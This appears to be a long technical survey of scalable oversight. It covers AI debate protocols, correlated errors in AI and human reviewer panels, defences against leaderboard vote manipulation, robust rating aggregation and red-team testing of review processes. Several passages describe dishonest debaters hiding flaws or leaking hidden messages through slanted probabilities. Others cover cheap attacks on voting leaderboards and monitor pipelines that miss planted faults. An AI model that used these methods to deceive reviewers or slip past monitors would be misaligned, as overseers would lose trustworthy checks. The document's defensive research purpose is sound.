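Proofs about debate give people a different role. Researchers model the task as a long computation that sometimes needs a person to answer a question, and they define the person's answers as correct. The verifier is an algorithm that must reach the right conclusion about the whole computation while asking very few of these questions. These proofs therefore address how much human judgment is needed, while Zhang, Foster and Sedoc address errors in that judgment.

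Classical interactive proofs do not help much here, because they need the computation in full mathematical detail, and nobody can write down human judgment that way. The verifier can ask for a human's answer but cannot inspect how the human reached it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gets around this by adding a second prover. One prover splits a claim into smaller claims, the other picks the one it considers false, and they repeat this until they reach a question that a person can answer. If each claim splits into ten and there are six levels of splitting, the full argument contains a million small questions, but the debate reaches only one of them.

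An example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for a code change like the shop's. A critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The reviewer then only has to look up which version is installed.

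Irving and colleagues proved that an efficient judge can settle a large class of problems this way, including many that would take far too long to solve directly. But they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. One debater writes out every step of the argument in a form that people can judge, the other disputes a step, and the verifier asks for human judgment on that step alone. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task, so a rater checking a legal contract would see a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

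They also covered people whose answers to the same question vary, and checked the main theorem for this case with the proof software Lean. Here the debater reports a probability for each step, and the verifier tests a disputed probability against repeated human judgments. The proof requires that small errors in these probabilities have only a limited effect on the outcome, and a constant K measures that effect.

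A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants, which imply about 20 million judgments of the disputed step when K = 1. There is little reason to keep constants small in such proofs, so a practical version would probably need far fewer judgments. The judgments must also be independent, so they can't come from one person who remembers her previous answer.

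The other drawback is that debaters must write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to go back to exploring a small part of the argument, which is when the most serious problem with debate arises.

### Flaws that neither side can find

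*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates, many about physics, with human debaters and human judges. Barnes and Christiano had improved the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous words and other tricks. But a dishonest debater could still often produce a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

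For example, take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Almost all of these claims are true. To identify a false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. This is like the timetable example, but with a million requirements. If only one claim is false, it would take about three million random checks to bring the chance of accepting the false answer below 5%.

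Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain why failing to find a factor proves so little. Their physics debates were more worrying because the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step being right. Judges therefore saw much the same dispute whether the argument was honest or dishonest, with one side saying that a mistake was unlikely and the other saying there was probably one somewhere. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The disagreement among Ought's participants suggests that Barnes and Christiano were right.

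### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Prover–estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
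4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gets a reward only if it correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward depends on the size of that error. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Any claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find itself.

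However, the estimator can also assign low probabilities to an honest argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100. If it needs only a majority and two thirds of the claims support it, ρ is 4. They argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right. That is sensible for scientific or legal evidence, but some true claims can be supported only by such arguments, including most claims that rest on mathematical proofs. The protocol fails by rejecting these true claims.

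Soundness does not require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator also has to tailor its strategy to the prover, and the bound on its computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is now the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 512 with three claims and about a billion with ten. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

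*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these limits with a simpler protocol. The first debater, Alice, splits her claim into parts and states which are true. The second, Bob, calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the parts. If the conclusion is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, so he never has to know which part is false. The debate then continues on that part.

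Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If a majority does not support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a paper picked at random from the 66 has more than a one-in-four chance of being one she got wrong. If she says that only 50 papers support the method, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to error.

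One run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the probability is at least 1/64, so 191 runs catch a false claim with at least 95% probability. Each run uses at most one human judgment, whereas checking the whole argument would take 99³, or almost a million. The guarantee holds for each individual question, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the questions. Bob's strategy also doesn't depend on Alice's.

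Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgment as a black box. For a given argument, the number of judgments any reliable checker needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ, so they call their protocol instance-optimal. A better protocol would have to exploit some known structure in how people judge, and they doubt that anyone can describe human judgment well enough to use the classical methods.

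However, the proof assumes that every human judgment is correct. If people get 1% of judgments wrong and one lost debate is enough to reject a claim, a true claim passes all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. Allowing a few losses would not help much, because a false claim may lose as few as 1.6% of its debates, which is hard to distinguish from the 1% that a true claim would lose through human error. People's error rate would have to be well below 1.6% (one in 64 judgments), or several people would have to answer each question.

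An argument that can survive mistakes may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They give a single-prover protocol for computations whose result stays the same when a small share ε of the human answers is wrong. In the most efficient version, the verifier spot-checks a number of judgments proportional to 1/ε, but this version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. The protocol needs an exact description of the computation before it starts, while debaters can break down a problem as they go. Earlier work had shown that a single prover cannot handle every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right.

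### A correct verdict and a slanted transcript

These guarantees all concern whether the final verdict is right. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a debater can still influence the reader in other ways when the verdict is honest. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests its owner neglected maintenance. Each piece of evidence is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the reader also forms a view on a question that nobody debated.

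In a model of the version of doubly-efficient debate for inconsistent human judgments, a debater with a hidden message shifts every reported probability slightly in one direction. If the shift is small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds to object, and the chance of winning hardly changes. But the transcript reveals more of the message as the number of steps grows, up to a fixed share. The model measures what an observer could in principle work out from the numbers, so it does not show that a human reader would be persuaded. The trial in which experts followed an agent's arbitrary preferences is better evidence of that danger.

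Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent challenge a persistent lean in a debater's reports across many steps. With this check, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts every report by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. To catch shifts that the ordinary check misses, the new check has to cover more than 256 steps, and the verifier has to collect human judgments for all of them. The check detects only a lean in a constant direction, so a debater who varied the direction according to a prearranged pattern might still convey the message.

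## Panels of reviewers and dishonest raters

Some of the debate protocols require a lower error rate than one person usually achieves. The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority view.

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a code change is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

P = 10·(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5·(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

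| Panel of five | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All honest, independent errors | 94% |
| One member always votes wrong | 82% |
| Two members always vote wrong | 51% |
| All honest, identical errors | 80% |

One dishonest member removes most of the benefit of a five-person panel, and with two the panel does much worse than a single honest reviewer. If all five members make the same errors, they agree on every case, so their verdict looks more convincing than one person's but is no more reliable.

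Giving every member a veto can protect against false acceptance, because a bad change then gets through only if all five miss the fault. If each misses 20% of faults independently, a bad change gets through 0.03% of the time, rising to 0.8% if two members dishonestly approve everything. But if each honest reviewer also rejects 20% of good changes, only about a third of good changes get through, and one hostile member can block them all. A veto therefore makes sense for actions that nobody can undo, but it would block too much routine work.

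### How shared errors shrink a panel

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava give a formula for the effect of shared errors in *SLMJURY* (2026), a study of small language models as judges. For K reviewers with error rate ε and an average correlation ρ̄ between the errors of each pair, the variance of the share of wrong votes is:

V = (1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ̄]

When V is small, the share of wrong votes stays close to ε, so a wrong majority is rare as long as ε is well below one half. With independent errors, V shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. With ρ̄ = 0.4, it never falls below 40% of its value for one reviewer. The same formula gives the number of independent reviewers that a panel is worth:

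K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ̄)

At ρ̄ = 0.4, five reviewers are worth 1.9 and a hundred are worth 2.5.

Laddha and colleagues formed every possible jury of three from their five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. These judges were given the correct answer, so shared errors can remain even when the task is mostly comparison.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine large models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies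 did not solve the problem, because each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and similarly found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when their designs and providers differed.

In Kohli's data, groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the models. This estimate may be too high because it treats people as interchangeable and uses their majority answer as the right one.

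Some of the correlation reflects hard questions. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found strong agreement between models across 27,842 test items, but almost no correlation remained after adjusting for difficulty. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. The results probably differ because Kohli judged difficulty by how much people disagreed, while Zinner's method infers it from the models' answers. If people find a question easy but most models get it wrong, the panel's verdict will be wrong whether this is classed as a shared error, as in Kohli, or as a hard question, as in Zinner.

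### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

In the largest test on real review work, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, December 2026) had up to eight AI models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the human reviews on record. Individual models agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, and they did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had identified. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

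Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also asked nine AI models to make the final decision on each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

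The study measures agreement with people, who can also misjudge papers. Its main count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems only they noticed. Even so, a conference that replaced three human reviewers with eight AI ones would probably gain nothing in accuracy and lose many of the criticisms it now receives.

Pooling works better when a panel collects definite errors instead of averaging scores. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best AI system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate. If eight reviewers each independently flag 5% of good papers by mistake, 34% of good papers receive at least one false flag.

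The overlap between reviewers' choices can be used to roughly estimate how many good papers they all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses an invented conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts find 120 of those acceptable. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The second reviewer therefore found 6 of the first reviewer's 36, or one in six. If it also found one in six of the acceptable papers the first reviewer missed, its other 30 finds came from a pool of 180, which leaves 150 that no reviewer nominated. If the reviewers tend to like the same papers, they overlap more than independent reviewers would, and 150 is a minimum.

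Nobody could learn any of this from the reviewers' agreement alone. Without the experts' verdicts, the nominations would be equally consistent with all the nominated papers being acceptable and with none of them being acceptable, unless the reviewers erred independently. To measure what the panel missed, the conference needs experts to check a random sample of the papers nobody nominated.

### One falsehood for the whole panel

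Correlated errors can arise by accident, but an adversary can also cause them. Suppose a summary contains a false statement so persuasive that every reviewer believes it. If 10% of cases contain such a statement and the five reviewers are otherwise independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Adding reviewers cannot raise that above 90%. If an adversary can put such a statement into every case, the majority is wrong every time.

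In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) tested a mild version of this by giving eight AI systems damaged records to repair. When each system received its own randomly chosen damage, the average failure rate was 59.2%, and all eight failed on 4.6% of records. When all eight received the same damage, the average was 59.9%, but joint failures rose to 7.0%. The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the similar averages illustrate why testing reviewers one at a time may not reveal the problem.

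Independence therefore has to come from how a team designs the review. The online shop could divide the work among three people:

- One runs the tests on a clean server and ignores the agent's report.
- Another, who knows the payment system, reads the diff before the agent's summary.
- The third checks the outside record of what the agent did.

A false summary could no longer mislead all three reviewers in the same way. The reviewers should also record their verdicts before they talk. If a team must show everyone the same documents, it can at least vary the order, so that one document does not shape everybody's first impression.

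When reviewers check different things, as in this team, one well-supported objection should be enough to stop the change. Only the third reviewer can see that the agent opened the password file, and in a majority vote the other two would outvote her. A majority vote makes more sense when all the reviewers check the same thing, but it is also easier then to fool them all at once.

### Bad votes in public rankings

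A public leaderboard cannot choose its reviewers or control how they work. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless and hostile voters using 55,000 published votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They followed three models ranked between 21 and 39. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one model rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. When hostile voters cast 10% of the votes to favour a chosen model, each of the three rose at least four places.

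The simulation assumed that the site filtered out hardly any bad votes, and it used a small part of Arena's data. Neighbouring models in the middle of a table may also have very similar scores, so a difference of five places can mean a small difference in quality. But developers advertise ranks, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing a few votes could also change which models came top, including on leaderboards for vision and web design.

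A bad vote is hard to recognise. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to compare answers to open questions, and the students still often disagreed, so a site that deleted every vote against the majority would delete honest opinions. Bad voters are easier to recognise, because people agree more about models overall than about individual answers. Someone whose votes imply a very unusual ranking of the models therefore stands out.

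*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied defences together with Arena's developers. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but the researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. In simulations with 1.7 million real votes, moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 hostile votes. The paper measures a defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack:

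cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number allowed per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The other terms are the costs of an account, of an action, and of learning to recognise the model. Without defences, the total cost was about $440. Requiring a login raises the cost of an account, a rate limit lowers m, and a test that is hard for bots raises the cost of each action. If an attack needs 30,000 actions and each account is limited to 100, the attacker needs 300 accounts.

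The site can also compare each user's votes with those of typical users. It calculates how likely an honest voter would be to cast the same votes, simulates many honest voters, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them look at least as unusual. An attacker may try to avoid detection by following the published ranking whenever the model they favour isn't involved. The site can respond by publishing slightly altered scores, so that it can detect anyone who copies them. Larger alterations catch more attackers but also give honest readers a more distorted ranking. If all of Arena's 10 million monthly users voted, a 1% threshold would flag about 100,000 honest people.

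*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests maintaining a trusted leaderboard beside the public one and investigating models whose positions on the two differ. None of these measures stops a rich attacker who hires real people to vote. In early 2025, Arena's developers did not know of any attempt to manipulate the ranking, and they were adding logins to the site's safeguards. The growth in votes since then should protect the rankings of established models, but a new model has few votes, so its ranking is easier to manipulate.

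### Weighting raters by reliability

Instead of excluding bad raters, a developer can give them less weight. If reviewers err independently and reviewer i is right with a known probability p_i, whichever answer is correct, the best weight for that reviewer's vote is:

w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

A reviewer who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, slightly more than two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time (2.77 together).

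The same idea applies to RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a reliability β. In the usual form, the chance that the rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is:

P(y preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(y) − r(y′)]))

where r is the true reward. If the rewards differ by 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0 picks at random. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse one.

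Developers have to estimate these reliabilities. They can use questions with known answers, which works if raters cannot recognise them and behave the same way on the rest. They can also measure how often each rater agrees with the others, which works if most raters are honest and err independently. If most raters collude, this second method gives the colluders the highest weights. Correlated errors also distort the weights, even without collusion. A standard agreement-based method lowered the accuracy of Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 70.7%. Even weights based on the correct answers would have raised it only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

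Weighting votes by raters' own confidence, as some debate experiments did, is no safer unless a team has checked that confidence on cases with known answers. Weighting also requires knowing who cast each vote. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs, so a later auditor often can't tell whether one person supplied most of the unusual labels.

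### When most raters may be dishonest

A majority of dishonest raters would seem to make the task hopeless. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that it isn't, provided the person who commissioned the ratings (the requester) can rate a few items herself. She wants to pick out the best items from a large set, and she does not know which raters to trust. The theorem assumes that:

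- at least a share α of the raters are reliable, and she knows a lower limit for α
- the reliable raters make independent errors and rank items roughly as she would
- she assigns items to raters at random
- her own ratings are right on average, with independent errors, and she makes them after everyone else has finished

The other raters can do anything. They may work together and know exactly how the honest raters behave.

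Reliable raters agree with each other, so their ratings form a large cluster. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The requester rates a few random items and picks the cluster whose ratings best match hers. Her ratings are necessary because dishonest raters could copy the honest pattern but apply it to the wrong items, and nobody could tell from the raters' ratings alone which group was honest.

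Two raters rarely see the same items, so the algorithm cannot compare the raters directly. It estimates which items each rater would put at the top, assuming that these choices follow only a few distinct patterns. It also allows every rater the same number of top items, so a spammer can't gain influence by praising half the collection.

Let β now be the share of items she wants to keep, and ε the loss in average quality she will tolerate. With at least 99% probability, the method succeeds if the workloads are at least constant multiples of:

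- 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater
- log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) ratings from the requester

When there are as many raters as items, neither the number of ratings needed from each rater nor the number needed from the requester grows with the size of the collection. But suppose 20% of raters are reliable, and the requester wants the top 10% of items and will accept a loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even without the constants, the formulas give 12.5 million ratings per rater and about 6,200 for the requester. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number per rater is probably not the best possible, but that the requester's is close to it. The theorem is more useful for its principle that a modest number of trustworthy ratings can be worth more than a large untrustworthy majority. But if many raters use the same AI model, their errors are no longer independent and the guarantee no longer holds.

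### Raters who want a different model

Some raters don't want to cause damage but will exaggerate to make the trained model suit their own tastes. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that the existing methods they examined are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case one strategic rater can make the result of one of them almost worthless to the group. They also proved that any fully strategyproof method for k raters can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The reason is a classic result about voting, which says that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

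Their compromise uses medians. Suppose five raters rate the importance of brevity at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.4 and the median is 3. If the last rater claims 100 instead of 5, the mean rises to 22.4 but the median stays at 3. If the first rater claims 5 instead of 2, the median moves to 4, further from what that rater wanted.

The algorithm estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious reading of those estimates. Because the estimates are uncertain, a rater can still gain a little by lying, at most in proportion to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling n would halve this limit if κ stayed the same.

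This guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.
- Raters choose between answers according to a standard probability model, and a dishonest one answers consistently as if they had different preferences.
- Training can adjust every feature independently of the others.
- The comparisons cover the possible behaviours well.

The requirement to adjust features independently is hard to meet, since an answer usually cannot become both shorter and more thorough. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the people the model should serve. A median protects against exaggeration, but someone who controls a majority of the accounts, such as three of five, still decides the result.

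### Are the raters people, and is the work theirs?

Logins, phone numbers and tests for bots make extra accounts harder to create, though some honest people will stop voting or vote differently once they are no longer anonymous. These checks also can't show who did the judging, because a real person with a verified account can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. If many raters do this, a human panel will make correlated errors, as a panel of AIs does.

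This may already be happening in scientific peer review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found signs that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording, although it's unclear how much of the change comes from AI use that leaves no trace. Software that detects AI-written text can't settle individual cases, because it flags some reviews that a person wrote and an AI only polished, and it may miss reviews that an AI wrote. A flag therefore justifies asking the reviewer questions but not discarding the review.

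Zhao and colleagues recommend asking raters for a short reason with each verdict, which makes careless voting more tedious, but a chatbot can write reasons too. A live conversation about a few randomly chosen cases is harder to fake, because the rater has to explain what they looked at and what would have changed their mind. Teams can also repeat some items or include seeded faults. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters can change the majority verdict, so teams should keep the original votes and report the result with and without the excluded raters.

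The online shop has an easier task because it knows its reviewers. It can give each of them a separate account, prevent anyone from approving their own change, and keep the coding agent from using a reviewer's account.

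## Testing the review process against an adaptive attacker

A review process can perform badly even if each part of it performs well. Suppose an AI monitor covers 95% of what a company's agents do and flags 90% of the serious faults it sees. An AI filter forwards 80% of those flags to people, who recognise 80% of the real faults they receive. The whole process then catches:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 55%

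An adversary who knows which activity the monitor does not cover can reduce that to zero.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in real records of agents' work to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. AI tools filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarising or the human review.

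### Designing the test

A test of the whole process needs four things:

- cases with known answers, some of them sound, so that reviewers cannot do well by rejecting everything
- an opposing team that knows the process and tries to obtain false acceptances
- reviewers who do not know which cases are tests
- comparisons with unaided review and with simply accepting the AI's answer

At the online shop, two engineers could take old code changes that the team now understands well, add faults to half of them, and try to get the changes approved. The engineers should know what the reviewers check and be told which attempts failed so that they can adjust, because defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

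The opposing team should also be independent. Zenko reports in *How Not to Red Team* that in 2015, US government auditors with no special training got weapons and fake explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners had done better in tests run by local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) than in tests run by an outside contractor, partly because they could recognise the local testers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the earlier pass rates probably overstated screeners' true performance. It also found that the TSA neither required local managers to act on recommendations from the tests nor tracked whether they did.

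*EduPanel* (2026) shows how to hide from reviewers which cases are tests. Twelve experts rated teaching videos first alone and then with an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with errors. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The study used 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores for comparison.

The test should also handle reviewers who run out of time the same way the real process does. In the court study by Worledge and colleagues, any requirement a participant had not decided on after ten minutes counted as satisfied. If a real process has such a rule, an attacker can benefit from making a case slow to read.

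Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their verdicts are right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A test should include silent defects, because one with only visible failures would make such reviewers look much better than they are. It should also include omissions, since every error that escaped all the AI systems in Litvak's study was an omission.

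Finally, a rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer found the actual fault. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* followed this rule by tying each catch to words the participant had written.

### Borrowing experts' answers

Researchers can use experts to supply the known answers. In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, the model is better at a task than the people who review its work but worse than experts. The reviewers try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. This puts the reviewers in roughly the position everyone will be in if models surpass experts.

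*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants could talk to a model while answering either specialist exam questions or, with a five-minute limit, questions about a 5,000-word story.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
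| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model closed 55% of the gap between working alone and expert performance on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. They closed only 40% and 37% of the gap between accepting the answers of the model at its best and expert performance. The second comparison is more relevant to oversight, but even it may overstate how well people can oversee the model. As Recchia and colleagues pointed out, people can beat the model by answering the questions they know and deferring to it on the rest.

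Only four people worked on each task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which reviewers of new claims can't do. Even when the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories.

The model was also trying to help, so the results concern honest mistakes. In a soundness test, testers would instead tell the model to argue for wrong answers. Researchers still use sandwiching for harder tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, applies it to software planning by users who cannot fully specify what they want or verify the result. But suitable tasks become scarcer as models overtake experts. Testers then need another way to know the right answer, such as planting a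 fault themselves.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

A judge's accuracy depends partly on how honest the model happens to be. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who always believes the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose the correct answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

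Their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), compares two versions of each case. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p_T. In the other, it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p_F. Then:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero. The process rewards honesty when the score is positive and lying when it is negative.

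The experiment used a related score that avoids infinite values. It simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), so it runs from −2 to 2:

| Process | Average score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Honesty had a larger advantage when the judge worked alone than after the judge questioned a consultant. Hearing one argument without asking questions made little difference, so questioning the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to mislead. Debate did best, but it was only slightly better than no help.

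The test used 100 school maths problems and one weak judge, GPT-4o mini, so the ranking may not hold for people or for harder questions. The dishonest models were also told to argue for a wrong answer, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently. The measure is still useful for human review because testers must present both honest and dishonest cases. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at the worst scores, because a process with a high average could still accept one kind of false claim every time.

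### What sixty failed attacks prove

Suppose the opposing team makes 60 attempts against the shop's process and all of them fail. If the true false acceptance rate is ε, the chance of this result is (1 − ε)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

For n attempts without a false acceptance, the bound is roughly 3/n, so reaching 1% takes about 300 attempts and reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 60 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to 7.7%.

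These figures assume independent attempts, and sixty rewordings of one idea are closer to one attempt than to sixty. The figures also apply only to attacks like those tried, and results from one reviewer may not apply to her colleagues.

An adaptive attacker also learns from each failure, so the attempts are not independent. To handle this, the shop can split the test into two stages. The attackers first spend a few weeks looking for weaknesses, with feedback after every attempt. They then choose their best strategy and stop changing it, and the shop measures its success rate on new cases with reviewers who have not seen it. If the attackers bring five strategies and the shop wants 95% confidence that all five have success rates below 5%, each strategy needs about 90 attempts, all of which must fail. The shop should also record how long the search lasted, because the bound does not cover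 strategies the attackers might have found with another month.

### Limiting attempts

Even a true success rate of 5% per attempt is too high if an adversary can keep trying, because twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. To keep the total risk over twenty attempts at 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be at most 0.26%, and demonstrating that would take almost 1,200 attacks with no successes.

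Limiting retries is much less burdensome. With three attempts, the adversary succeeds 14% of the time. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of honest changes, independently on each attempt, 99.9% of honest changes still get through within three attempts. With only one attempt, the adversary succeeds 5% of the time and 90% of honest changes get through.

A retry limit works only if the review process links related submissions. An agent might split a rejected change into smaller ones or send it to another reviewer. The shop should therefore link changes that belong to the same task or affect the same files, count them against one limit, and show reviewers the earlier rejections. Software outside the agent's control has to do the linking.

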